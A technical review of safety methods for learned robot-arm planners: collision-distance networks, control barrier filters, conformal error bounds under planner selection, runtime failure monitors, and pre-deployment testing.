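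A test of the funnel planner measured the effect on safety by checking 10,000 points inside each of 10,000 balls that its network had marked as collision-free. The balls were drawn around configurations of a six-joint arm. In 6% of them, at least one point was in collision. The radius was too large by less than 0.061 radians in 99.9% of cases, so the planner uses that figure as a safety margin. The obstacles were simulated spheres, which are simpler than real objects such as dishes on a shelf.

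Configuration-space distances help planners reach the goal. Li, Chi and colleagues tested the same planners on a seven-joint arm with learned distances in configuration space and in workspace. Four optimisation solvers succeeded in 91% to 93% of trials with configuration-space distance and 38% to 51% with workspace distance. Two other planners improved by 14 and 10 percentage points with configuration-space distance. Success meant reaching the goal without a collision, so these figures do not separate collisions from motions that got stuck. Li, Chi and colleagues give getting stuck as the main problem with workspace distance. They also used both distances in the same formulas, although configuration-space distance is in radians and workspace distance is in metres, so part of the gap may come from tuning.

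### Smooth paths through unsafe space

Planners usually smooth a trajectory in a separate step. The funnel planner first finds a path with good clearance, then replaces its corners with curves that bend as little as possible while staying inside tubes that should be collision-free. Long and colleagues fit similar curves, called Bézier curves, inside a chain of balls. Each curve stays within the region spanned by the few control points that define it, so a ball that contains all the control points also contains the whole curve.

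This guarantees that the curve stays in the ball, but the learned distance sets the ball's radius, so an overestimate can still make the plan unsafe. Gentle motion is still useful because it is easier for the motors to follow and less likely to crack a plate. But the robot sometimes has to leave a smooth path to stay safe. When Long and colleagues simulated moving obstacles, the controller without a filter usually failed. With their robust filter, the robot strayed about ten times as far from the planned path as it did without a filter.

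### Why a classifier warns too late

The best evidence that smoothness matters for safety filters comes from LatentCBF, a control barrier function learned from camera images, which Nakamura and colleagues published in November 2025. Like the earlier latent safety filter, it learns its margin function ℓ from images labelled safe or failed. The labels don't include how close a safe image is to failure, so a classifier trained on them can give nearly the same high score to a bag of sweets lying flat and to one about to spill. The value V, the worst margin ahead under the safest actions, then also stays high until failure is very close.

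LatentCBF accepts an action a if

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α(Q(z, a_safe) − ε)

where z is the current state in the world model, Q(z, a) is the safety value after taking action a, and a_safe is the fallback policy's action. The small number ε allows for learning errors, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how early the filter intervenes. From the actions it accepts, the filter chooses the one closest to what the task policy wanted.

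Suppose α is 0.9 and ε is zero. With a classifier margin, the fallback action might score 0.95 and every other action at least 0.94. The limit is 0.855, so the filter accepts every action, including a diagonal pull that will soon spill the bag. With a gradual margin, the fallback might score 0.50, a slide along the table 0.47, and the diagonal pull 0.40. The limit is then 0.45, so the filter replaces the pull with the slide.

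### From a smooth margin to a smooth value

Nakamura and colleagues prove that a gradual margin keeps the value function gradual, under certain conditions. In training, they use a discounted version of the value:

V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

Here f(s, a) is the next state, and the discount γ is slightly below 1. L_ℓ and L_V are the Lipschitz constants of the margin and the value. L_f is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states when the robot takes the same action in both.

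If the current margin is the smaller term in the minimum, V changes no faster than ℓ. If the future value is smaller, the bound becomes

L_V ≤ (1 − γ)L_ℓ + γL_f L_V

Solving for L_V and combining the two cases gives

L_V ≤ L_ℓ × max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}

as long as γL_f is below 1.

| Discount γ | Dynamics constant L_f | γL_f | Bound on L_V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.969 | 1.61 L_ℓ |
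| 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.045 | None, because the condition fails |
| 0.995 | 1.02 | 1.015 | None, because the condition fails |

With a discount of 0.95, the theorem applies only if L_f is below about 1.053. Nakamura and colleagues trained their filter for the real arm with a discount of 0.995, which lowers the limit to about 1.005. Contact can easily push L_f above this limit. If a fingertip catches the edge of a bag in one case and misses by a millimetre in another, the next states may be very different. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions may not hold in a world model's latent space and that contact can weaken the bound. They use the theorem as a reason to try smoother margins.

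Even where the theorem applies, it limits only how fast V changes, and V may still have the wrong sign. A smaller L_ℓ does not help by itself, because dividing ℓ and ε by ten also divides V by ten and leaves the filter's decisions unchanged. It does help if the margin ℓ falls gradually, relative to its whole range, as failure approaches.

To obtain one, Nakamura and colleagues borrowed a technique from image generation. Their training loss has three parts:

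1. One part pushes the average score of safe states up and that of failed states down.
2. A gradient penalty, (‖∇ℓ‖ − β)², pushes the slope towards a small target β at random points on straight lines between safe and failed states.
3. A sign loss keeps safe states above zero and failed states below it.

This needs no extra labels. But a straight line between two latent states may not correspond to any motion the robot could make, so a margin half as large does not necessarily mean failure is half as far away.

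### What the gradient penalty changed

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the penalty on a simulated car steering between two obstacles. It cut the largest change in the margin between consecutive steps from 1.2 to 0.17. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. Safe states wrongly marked as failures fell from 2.5% to 0.6% of all states, but failures wrongly marked as safe rose from 0.63% to 1.0% of all states, or from about 5% to about 7% of the failures.

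They then compared two filters on 100 trajectories each. One switches fully to the fallback policy, and the other adjusts the action. Without a filter, 41% of trajectories were safe.

| Margin | Filter | Average change to the action | Safe trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | Switching | 1.5 | 97% |
| Without penalty | Adjusting | 1.3 | 97% |
| With penalty | Switching | 2.0 | 100% |
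| With penalty | Adjusting | 1.1 | 100% |

The paper reports 45% smoother interventions, based on a fall from 2.0 to 1.1 in how much the filter changes the steering. This figure compares two filters that use the same smooth margin. Without the penalty, the corresponding fall was 13%. Between the two adjusting filters, the penalty reduced the average change by only about 15%, and it made no difference at a lower α. The rise in safe trajectories from 97 to 100 could be chance.

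The benefit was clearer on the real arm with the open bag of sweets. The unfiltered policy spilled in 62% of trials, while all three filters below prevented every spill. Each method had 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting arrangements.

| Filter | Safe lifts | Bag left on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Switching, with penalty | 38% | 62% |
| LatentCBF without penalty | 38% | 62% |
| LatentCBF with penalty | 80% | 20% |

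The smoother margin more than doubled the rate of safe success without changing the observed spill rate. With the penalty added, success rose from 0% to 100% in the arrangement where the unfiltered policy always spilled, and from 15% to 40% in the arrangement where the policy sometimes chose a good grasp. In the remaining trials of the second arrangement, the robot never lifted the bag, partly because the filter sometimes pushed the policy into situations unlike its demonstrations.

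LatentCBF also uses mixed training data. A filter usually learns Q from the fallback policy's own actions, which may never include grasping or dragging the bag. Nakamura and colleagues instead ran the task policy in half of the training episodes. To test this change separately, they compared versions with and without mixed data, both with the gradient penalty, on a scripted diagonal lift that always spilled without a filter. The version without mixed data moved erratically, spilled in 20% of trials and did worse than the full method.

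In these experiments, mixed data reduced spills, and smoothness let the robot finish the task. The evidence for mixed data is weaker because the published plot shows only ten motions per filter. Nakamura and colleagues also did not test all four combinations, with and without mixed data and with and without smoothness, on one task.

### Checking the space between grid points

A known Lipschitz constant helps safety more directly, by extending a check at separate points to the space between them. Suppose every configuration lies within δ of a grid point, and a barrier function h has Lipschitz constant L. If h is at least Lδ at every grid point, it cannot fall below zero anywhere.

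This works well in two dimensions. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes a system with two state variables, each running from −1 to 1. Covering that square with a grid spaced at 0.02 takes about 10,000 points.

Suppose each joint of a seven-joint arm turns through 6 radians and the grid spacing is 0.05 radians. That gives 120 values per joint and 120⁷, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁴, grid points. The network built by Li, Chi and colleagues computed 100,000 distances in 4.6 milliseconds on one graphics card. At that speed, checking the whole grid against a single obstacle point would take about 190 days. A depth camera returns thousands of obstacle points, which change whenever an object moves.

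Even that grid would be too coarse to show that the learned distance is right. A configuration can be up to 0.025 × √7, or 0.066, radians from the nearest grid point. The network's output can change by up to L per radian and the true distance by up to 1, so the error can change by up to L + 1 per radian. If L is 1, the error can be 0.13 radians larger between grid points than at them, more than twice the funnel planner's safety margin. Keeping the error within 0.06 radians would take about 9 × 10¹⁶ points, even if the network were exactly right at every one.

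The argument also needs a true upper limit on L. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes estimating the constant from pairs of sampled states, but this gives only a lower limit because the samples may miss the steepest place. The number of samples its certification method needs also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) avoids the estimate for the learned function by building a network whose constant is known in advance. It then uses branch and bound, which divides the space into boxes and subdivides only those where the check is still inconclusive. Such methods reduce computation. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) certified one small barrier in under 9 seconds, but it still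 reports running times that grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

A grid check without a Lipschitz bound can find faults but cannot rule them out. *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) reports such a check on a learned barrier with two state variables. The grid had 25,036 points covering the full range of sampled velocities, and at 1,797 of them no permitted command could satisfy the barrier's condition. The paper describes the result as a numerical check and "not a certificate".

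Applying the Lipschitz argument to a single planned path takes few checks. A path 3 radians long needs about 60 checks at a spacing of 0.05 radians, and the whole path is safe if the true clearance at each one is above 0.025 radians. Long and colleagues reduce the number of checks further by taking longer steps where the clearance is large. Their planner needed about 280 checks to search for a path with a six-joint arm, compared with at least 2,700 for the alternatives. The checks guarantee a safe path only if the distance at each one is correct, and the network's Lipschitz constant is not evidence of that.

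### Separating smoothness from accuracy

A simulation could vary smoothness while holding accuracy fixed. Researchers would start with the exact configuration-space distance for an arm at several shelves and add one of two kinds of artificial error. Both kinds would have the same range of sizes and the same share of overestimates near contact, but one would vary slowly across configuration space and the other rapidly. The same planner would use each version, with the same starting paths and computing time. Researchers would count collisions separately from failures to reach the mug.

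Rapidly varying errors would probably trap a gradient planner in more local minima, so it would reach the mug less often. Slowly varying errors might cause more collisions, because an overestimate that covers a wide region can make several neighbouring waypoints look safe. A further run could halve both the size of the errors and the distance over which they vary. This would improve accuracy without changing the slopes, so gentler slopes could not explain any fall in collisions.

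For LatentCBF, the equivalent test would run all four combinations of gradient penalty and mixed data on the same lifting task, using margin functions that miss the same share of failures. It would also need more trials, because 60 lifts without a spill are consistent with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 lifts without a spill.

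## Whether uncertainty estimates hold where the planner goes

Engineers calibrate an error bound on one set of situations, but the planner chooses the situations in which the robot relies on it. CROWS, for example, derives its safety buffers from 100,000 sample motions. An optimiser minimising a cost function may return a motion unlike most of these, and the buffers may not hold for it.

### How selection breaks a 90% guarantee

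Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Independent cases from a single source satisfy this. Given nine old errors, the new error has a one-in-ten chance of being the largest, so the largest old error bounds it 90% of the time.

Suppose engineers test many random grasps and find that the true cost exceeds the predicted cost by more than 0.2 in 10% of them. The planner then compares ten grasps with the same true cost and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. This is the grasp whose cost the network underestimates most, so the 0.2 bound fails for it whenever it fails for any of the ten. If the errors are independent, the bound holds for the chosen grasp with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

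| Grasps compared | Chance that a 90% bound holds for the chosen grasp | Reliability each bound needs to restore 90% | Fewest calibration examples for that reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 2 | 81% | 95% | 19 |
| 10 | 35% | 99% | 99 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99.9% | 999 |

The third column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of options. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) gives the same correction for choosing the smallest of several prediction sets. With this correction, a search with 30 rounds of 300 candidates would need about 90,000 calibration examples. Even then, the correction would not strictly cover the cross-entropy method (CEM), because CEM does not fix its candidates in advance.

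The second column shows the worst case for independent errors. The effect shrinks when one grasp is clearly better than the rest, as with the optimizer's curse.

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *JEPA-Shield*, their method for parking simulated vehicles using a world model. Their bound covers the whole predicted path but not all the planner's candidates at once, so they have to assume that the selected plan is exchangeable with the calibration data. The system also keeps a stopping manoeuvre ready. It violated no constraint in 288 trials, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. Without the shield, 34.4% of runs on the tractor-trailer task were unsafe. Selection therefore does not always make a bound fail in practice, even where the proof no longer applies.

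### When the bound changes the plan

One remedy is to calibrate on the planner's own choices by running it in many sample scenes, executing the plan it selects in each, and recording the errors. The calibration plans and future plans are then selected the same way, so the guarantee holds as long as the scenes come from the same source and the planner doesn't change. But if the planner uses the resulting error bound as a safety margin, it will choose different plans from those in the calibration data.

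Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, studied a harder version of this problem, in which people or other robots also react to the new plan. They recalibrate after each update and add an allowance for the change in the robot's commands:

r_new = q + β‖π_new − π_old‖

Here q is the bound measured under the old plan π_old, and β limits how far the others' paths can shift when the robot's commands change. The new plan depends on r_new, so the radius appears on both sides. If the plan changes gradually with the radius, a number κ below 1 can summarise both effects. When q is below the old radius, the solution is

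r_new = (q + κr_old)/(1 + κ)

In a simulation with six quadcopters, the radius started at 8 m. With q at about 1.31 m and κ at 0.6, the first update reduced it to 3.82 m. After five updates it was about 1 m.

A second simulation, with a coverage target of 90%, had a car drive near a pedestrian who moved away from it. With only one calibration, the pedestrian left the predicted region in almost every run. Recalibrating without the allowance failed just as badly in the early episodes, while recalibrating with it kept coverage at the target. The quadcopter test is weaker evidence because all the methods avoided every collision. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves and reacted little to the changes.

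Each update took 1,000 runs with the pedestrian and 200 with the quadcopters. β could be very large for an arm among dishes, since moving a fingertip by a millimetre can determine whether a dish falls. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead reweights the old calibration data to account for how the new policy was selected.

Bao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, avoid the dependence on the planner's choice by calibrating a whole set of decisions. For the shelf, their method would work like this:

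1. Define a family of permitted sets, for example all motions that stay at least λ from the predicted obstacles.
2. For each calibration scene, find the smallest λ that removes every motion that would really have collided.
3. Set λ for new scenes at the conformal quantile of those values.
4. Let the planner minimise any cost it likes within the remaining set.

With the chosen probability, every motion in the set is safe, so the planner cannot select an unsafe one even if the grasp scores are badly wrong. This guarantee requires the new scene to be exchangeable with the calibration scenes. The second step is also difficult for a seven-joint arm, because it involves searching for the unsafe motion that is hardest to exclude. Bao and colleagues offer ways to replace the exact search with a cautious upper bound, which keeps the guarantee but shrinks the set.

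### Why ensemble members can share a blind spot

An ensemble's spread can understate its error even before the planner's selection makes the problem worse. The error of network i is b + eᵢ, where b is common to all the networks and eᵢ is specific to that one. The spread depends only on the eᵢ, because b shifts every prediction equally. If no training mug was full, five networks might all predict a cost of about 0.20 for lifting a full mug when the true cost is 0.80. The kσ term in the cautious cost μ + kσ would then add almost nothing.

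The networks share training data, inputs and design, so they can easily share a large b. In a related result, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that linear models with more parameters than training examples disagree in proportion to the spread of their random starting weights. Doubling that spread would double the reported uncertainty without any change in the data.

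Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested an ensemble of three predictors on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They used DINO-WM, the world model used in many of the failed plans described earlier. A separate network converted the model's predictions into block positions, so they could compare the predictors' disagreement with physical error. They then changed the simulated world partway through 200 runs.

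On a slippery floor, the physical error in one-step predictions rose to 2.79 times normal, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times normal. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flagged only 2% of these runs. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. Under familiar conditions, disagreement ranked one-step errors fairly well, but its ranking was close to chance over long imagined motions, which are what a planner evaluates.

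Khan and Šiljak found that the fault arose because each predictor receives the pusher's velocity as a number but has to infer the block's motion from images, and none took account of how the block responded to earlier pushes. More varied starting weights would not supply that information. The two researchers trained their networks far less than the released model, but found the same cause in both. The evidence against ensembles is limited to certain kinds of error, and AVO's ensemble did prevent many dropped screwdrivers.

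### Bounds that widen away from the data

A bound can also account for distance from the calibration data. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) combines weighted conformal prediction with system level synthesis, a control method that plans a path together with the feedback that corrects deviations from it. One network predicts the robot's next state, and a second estimates the likely size and direction of that prediction's error for each state and command.

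The method bounds the error at a planned state and command by giving each calibration example a weight of ρᵈ, where d is its distance from the plan and ρ is at most 1, so nearby examples count most. The weighted errors set the size of an ellipsoid that should contain the true error. System level synthesis then computes how such errors could accumulate over 15 steps, and the planner must keep the resulting tube of possible states clear of obstacles.

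At a planned point, the bound holds with probability at least

1 − α − Σ wᵢDᵢ

where the wᵢ are the weights after scaling, and Dᵢ measures how much the calibration guarantee could suffer from a difference between example i and the plan. If the distribution of errors changes by at most ε per unit of distance, the loss is at most Σ wᵢ · 2εdᵢ. A further term covers deviations from the planned path. Engineers do not normally know ε, so the formula explains what reduces coverage without telling them how much remains.

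The method can also return an infinite bound, because it treats the new case as an infinitely large error with a weight of 1 before scaling. For example, if 2,250 calibration examples all lie at the same distance from the new case and ρ is 0.5, the bound becomes infinite beyond a distance of about 3.9 at the error rate used in the tests, 0.1/15 per step.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. In the hardest car test, the start and goal lay in separate training regions, and the car had to cross ground outside both regions to reach the goal.

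| Planner | Car, successes in 10 runs | Quadcopter, successes in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No error bound | 8 | 4 |
| Same error bound everywhere | 9 | no result |
| Bound that depends on state and command | 10 | 8 |

One of the two quadcopter failures was numerical and caused no collision. Ten runs are too few to rank the car planners, though the quadcopter result is more encouraging. The main weakness appeared in another car test, where the errors fell outside the ellipsoids when the car first entered unfamiliar ground. They returned inside as the car collected new data, so the bound was least reliable on entry, when the planner needed it most.

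The proof also requires the visited states to be independent of the calibration data, but the planner uses that data to choose its path. Replanning adds to the risk. At 0.1/15 per executed step, the error rates alone add up to 100% after 150 steps, so the proof guarantees nothing for runs that long.

Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a robot arm. For a seven-joint arm, contact is a greater obstacle than the number of state variables, which is 14 compared with the quadcopter's 12. The theory assumes that errors change gradually from one state to the next, but the error in predicting a mug's motion can jump when a finger touches the handle.

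### Failure alarms during execution

If no bound is certain to hold in advance, a monitor can check the robot while it works. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor for policies that imitate demonstrations, which combines two signals. The first is the error of a small network trained on images from successful runs to copy the output of a fixed random network. This error is large when the camera image is unfamiliar. The second is how scattered the policy's proposed actions are when it samples many of them for the same image.

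Römer and colleagues set the alarm thresholds from 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. The tasks included stacking blocks and folding a rope. They summed each signal over a short window so that one odd image would not trigger an alarm.

| Alarm rule | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Average alarm time, as a share of the longest run |
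|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either signal, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

FIPER's guarantee limits false alarms on successful runs in familiar conditions, but it does not limit missed failures. It also does not cover the sensitive threshold in the first row, which gave the best overall results. The conformal band's target false-alarm rates were between 1% and 10%, but it flagged 16% of successful runs, some of which took place in unfamiliar conditions.

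Engineers need examples of failure to bound the share that a warning system misses. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked people to stop a quadcopter's flight when it looked unsafe, then calibrated a warning on the states where people stopped it. With 25 failures, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or about 4%. Guaranteeing 1% would take 99 failures. An alarm at the moment the person would have intervened counts as a success, so engineers who want an earlier warning must label earlier states as unsafe.

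*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets targets for both false alarms and early detection. Its monitor, VLA-TuG, reads a robot policy's internal features and learns from the moments before a failure. If the calibration data cannot support both targets, the method returns no threshold. It returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the targets. In all the other runs, both targets held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of those runs, compared with at most 21% for two older calibration methods.

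A threshold can be reliable even when the underlying signal is weak. VLA-TuG caught 47.6% of failures in time on familiar real-robot tasks and 25.8% on unfamiliar ones, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would catch about 20% at best. *CheckVLA* (2026), which uses a world model to monitor mobile robots with arms, reports catching 70.4% of 186 natural failures in time, with an effective lead of 10.6 steps.

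### Which monitors would suit a planner

A planner that minimises a learned cost could use FIPER's image signal with little change, since the signal needs only camera images and successful runs. It would detect an unfamiliar shelf but could miss a bad plan on a familiar shelf. Applying the signal to predicted images may not help, because planners can select bad plans whose predicted outcomes look familiar.

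The spread of proposed actions would be a poor uncertainty estimate for a planner that uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), because CEM's samples end up close together whether the plan is good or bad. Engineers could instead compare plans from several independent searches, but one large error in the learned cost could lead all of them to the same bad plan.

VLA-TuG's network would need retraining on the planner's own features and failures. Its calibration method would transfer more easily because it works with any score. If engineers ran the calibration on plans that the planner had chosen and executed, the data would already reflect the effect of that selection.

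The difference between the predicted and observed next state is also easy to compute for any planner with a world model. In the test by Khan and Šiljak, this difference doubled on the slippery floor while disagreement fell, but the robot can measure it only after acting. During a slow lift, that is early enough to detect that a mug is heavier than expected, but it is too late if the first movement knocks the mug over.

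### The price of caution

Wider bounds leave fewer permissible motions. In the quadcopter simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a measure of progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68 as the safety radius shrank from 8 m to 1 m. Srinivasan and colleagues found that a penalty for leaving the calibration data made the car take a longer path. A narrow shelf may have no room for a longer path, in which case the arm stops, as when an earlier safety filter left most bags of sweets on the table.

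Stopping is a reasonable response for a car, and hovering for a quadcopter, but a robot arm that stops suddenly may spill what it is holding. Suppose it carries a mug of coffee at 0.5 m/s and brakes evenly over 0.1 seconds. The deceleration of 5 m/s² tilts the coffee's surface by about 27 degrees, so in a mug 8 cm wide the coffee rises about 2 cm at the front, before any sloshing. Braking over 0.5 seconds reduces the rise to 0.4 cm but increases the stopping distance from 2.5 cm to 12.5 cm. An emergency stop that protects a person may have to spill the coffee, but an alarm about a doubtful grasp should usually trigger a gentler response, such as lowering the mug to the nearest clear surface.

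The share of alarms that are false also rises as the robot improves. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 attempts fail, and a monitor has the rates in the first row of the FIPER table. It raises about 46 correct alarms and 333 false ones, so roughly seven in eight are false. An operator who checks each alarm and usually finds nothing wrong has good reason to stop checking. VLA-TuG's targets guarantee that at least 58% to 71% of alarms are genuine on familiar tasks, but that figure would fall if the robot failed less often.

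### Testing bounds on the planner's own choices

Theory guarantees coverage when the planner and the conditions both stay the same, so a useful experiment would change one at a time. Researchers would have a real arm grasp mugs using a learned cost, and would calibrate a 90% error bound twice, once on random motions and once on plans the planner selected. They would then measure how often each bound held as they separately increased the search from 10 to 10,000 candidates, used the bound as a constraint, and switched to heavier mugs. With 300 executed plans per condition, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points. They would also count completed tasks and record whether each alarm left enough time to stop safely with the mug in the gripper.

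If the bound from random motions were the only one to fail as the search grew, engineers could solve much of the problem by calibrating on the planner's choices. If the other bound failed once the planner used it as a constraint, they would need to recalibrate after each change, with an allowance like the one for the pedestrian. If both held until the mugs became heavier, the robot would need to measure their weight.

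## What testing before deployment can establish

A test supports claims only about the conditions it sampled. Measuring a collision network's errors at random arm configurations shows engineers how accurate it is at those kinds of configurations. Watching an arm fetch a mug 20 times shows them roughly how often it fails with similar mugs and shelves. Engineers can repeat a test of one component thousands of times, but it leaves out the planner, whereas physical trials cover the whole robot but each take minutes of someone's time.

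### Testing the distance network alone

In October 2026, researchers at ABB Robotics and Uppsala University published a detailed test of a learned collision distance in *Funnel planning and control for manipulators using neural Signed Configuration Distance Functions*. Their network estimates a six-joint arm's configuration-space distance to spherical obstacles.

Labels for such a network are hard to compute. The group's earlier method, from *A neural signed configuration distance function for path planning of picking manipulators* (2025), worked for three free joints but is impractical for six. The researchers therefore divided the boundary of the collision region into 125,000 slices, one for each combination of the three joints nearest the base at 50 angles per joint, and used the distance to the nearest slice as the label. A separate network supplied the distances within each slice, so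 some training labels may have been wrong.

The planner's safety margin comes from the test in which 6% of 10,000 supposedly collision-free balls contained a collision. The researchers tested 100 balls for each of 100 obstacles absent from the training data. If any of the points sampled in a ball was in collision, they measured how far the ball's radius exceeded the distance from its centre to the nearest such point. The average overestimate was 0.001 radians, the 99th percentile was 0.033, and the 99.9th percentile, which is used as the margin, was 0.061.

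By construction, about 10 of the 10,000 balls had errors larger than that margin. The true number may be higher, because random points can miss a thin overlap between a ball and the collision region. Suppose a ball has a radius of 1 radian, but a flat stretch of the collision boundary lies 0.95 radians from its centre, so the network is wrong by 0.05 radians. In six dimensions, the part of the ball beyond the boundary holds about 0.004% of its volume, so 10,000 uniformly random points would all miss it about 64% of the time, and the test would record no error. With an error of 0.1 radians, the points would all miss the overlap only about 1% of the time.

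The test also used random configurations, whereas the planner moves its path towards configurations with a large predicted clearance, which makes it more likely to choose ones where the clearance is overestimated. A path also needs several balls. If it needed 50 and each had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the margin, about 5% of paths would include at least one that did. In the researchers' planning test, a conventional checker found no collisions on 100 paths, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

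The paper's theorem guarantees that the controller keeps the arm inside a funnel around the planned trajectory, even when unknown but bounded forces push it. The funnel's radius at each moment is the signed distance at the planned configuration, minus a margin. The derivation assumes the true distance function, but the experiments use the network's estimate instead. The funnel is free of collisions only if its radius does not exceed the true distance. If the network predicts 0.30 radians where the true distance is 0.22, subtracting the margin of 0.061 leaves a radius of 0.239, and the arm can hit the obstacle without leaving the funnel.

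The proof also assumes exact measurements and a motor command that changes continuously. In simulations where the command changed once per millisecond and the measured velocity contained errors, the network's wider funnels withstood larger errors than narrow fixed funnels did.

The margin does not cover errors outside the network, such as a wrong camera estimate of a dish's position or a part of the dish that extends beyond the spheres representing it. A network trained on the empty gripper does not account for a mug in the gripper, which can hit the shelf too.

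### Testing the cost and the planner together

Because a planner selects candidates that the cost underrates, engineers need to test the two together. A simulator suits this test because it provides the mug's exact position and shows whether the mug slipped. The test has four steps:

1. Draw 200 new shelf scenes and keep them fixed.
2. Run the planner in every scene with several search budgets, for example 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates, and save the predicted cost of each chosen plan.
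3. Execute every chosen plan and compute its true cost from what happened.
4. Execute one randomly chosen candidate per scene as well, to measure the cost's error without selection.

Suppose the averages come out as follows.

| Plan executed | Predicted cost | True cost | Successes in 200 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 0.50 | 0.51 | 98 |
| Best of 100 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 168 |
| Best of 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 172 |
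| Best of 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 156 |

The learned cost looks accurate on random candidates. With 1,000 candidates, its predictions are already too low, but the plans are still slightly better than with 100. With 10,000, the predicted cost keeps falling while the true cost rises.

Because both search budgets are tested on the same scenes, engineers can check whether a drop from 172 successes to 156 is likely to be chance by counting the scenes whose outcome changed. For example, 24 scenes might go from success to failure with the longer search, and 8 from failure to success. If the longer search made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The engineers could then cap the search at 1,000 candidates, or repair the learned cost function and repeat the test. The adversarial rate summarises the same kind of loss. For a policy trained on a learned reward,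 the pre-training check from *CRITICHACK* serves a similar purpose.

The cap should limit the number of candidates rather than the search time. A planner that searches for a fixed time examines more candidates on a faster computer, so a hardware upgrade could move the robot from the third row of the table to the fourth.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Randomly drawn scenes seldom contain the combinations of conditions that make a fairly reliable robot fail. In *ROBOMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained a network to look for such combinations. They ran a robot policy under chosen variations, such as different object colours, table sizes and lighting, and labelled each run a success or a failure. They trained a second network to convert the image and a short description of each run into 512 numbers, so that runs with the same outcome were close together.

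Reinforcement learning then trained a search policy to move through this space towards failures. Each outcome came from the nearest recorded run, so the search needed no further robot trials. The method ranks variations, including untested ones, by how likely they are to cause failure.

Given a pair of one success and one failure, the search policy ranked the failure as riskier 81% of the time, averaged over three simulated tasks. Guessing would give 50%, and the best vision-language model that Sagar and colleagues tried scored 54%. On 21 variations not seen in training, accuracy ranged from 61% to 80%, depending on the task. In a small test on a real robot arm, the method correctly ranked one unfamiliar object among three familiar ones. A guess would be right one time in four.

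Retraining a simulated lifting policy on the highest-ranked failures raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%, while retraining on all the known failures raised it to only 85.5% and used about seven times as much data. But someone still has to choose the variations the search starts from. If every recorded run used an empty mug, the search has no data showing that a full one is a problem.

Engineers can also map the conditions systematically. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, simulated a hand-written pick-and-place controller while varying eight conditions, including the object's weight, size and friction. For a Franka arm, 10,000 runs covered the whole range evenly, and another 10,000 concentrated on conditions where the arm had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. The fitted boundary gives the friction coefficient at which success and failure are equally likely for an object of m kilograms:

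μ* = (1.469 + 0.419m)/(3.691 − 1.400m)

This is 0.49 for an empty 0.3 kg mug and 0.60 when the mug holds 0.3 kg of coffee, so filling a glazed mug might move it off the safe side of the boundary. The formula is a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of only 0.78.

With the same controller, the arm succeeded in 33.3% of the evenly spread runs and 63.9% of the concentrated ones. Neither figure predicts how often it would succeed in a factory, because neither set of conditions matches a factory's.

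### From failures to a failure rate

To estimate a failure rate, engineers have to weight each scene by how often it would occur. Random simulation is slow when failures are rare. Gao (2021), in *Representing Unstructured Environments for Robotic Manipulation*, studied a system that locates key points on a mug and then plans how to pick up and place the mug. The key points were off by more than 4 cm in about one in 15,000 simulated scenes (0.0067%).

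Gao used multi-level splitting, which reaches rare failures in stages:

1. Simulate 1,000 scenes and find the error that the worst 10% exceed, say 2 cm.
2. Make small random changes to those worst scenes, accepting only changes that keep the error above 2 cm, until there are 1,000 scenes again.
3. Find the error that the worst 10% of the new scenes exceed, and repeat until the threshold reaches 4 cm.
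4. Multiply the fractions. Four stages of 10% give a failure rate of 0.01%.

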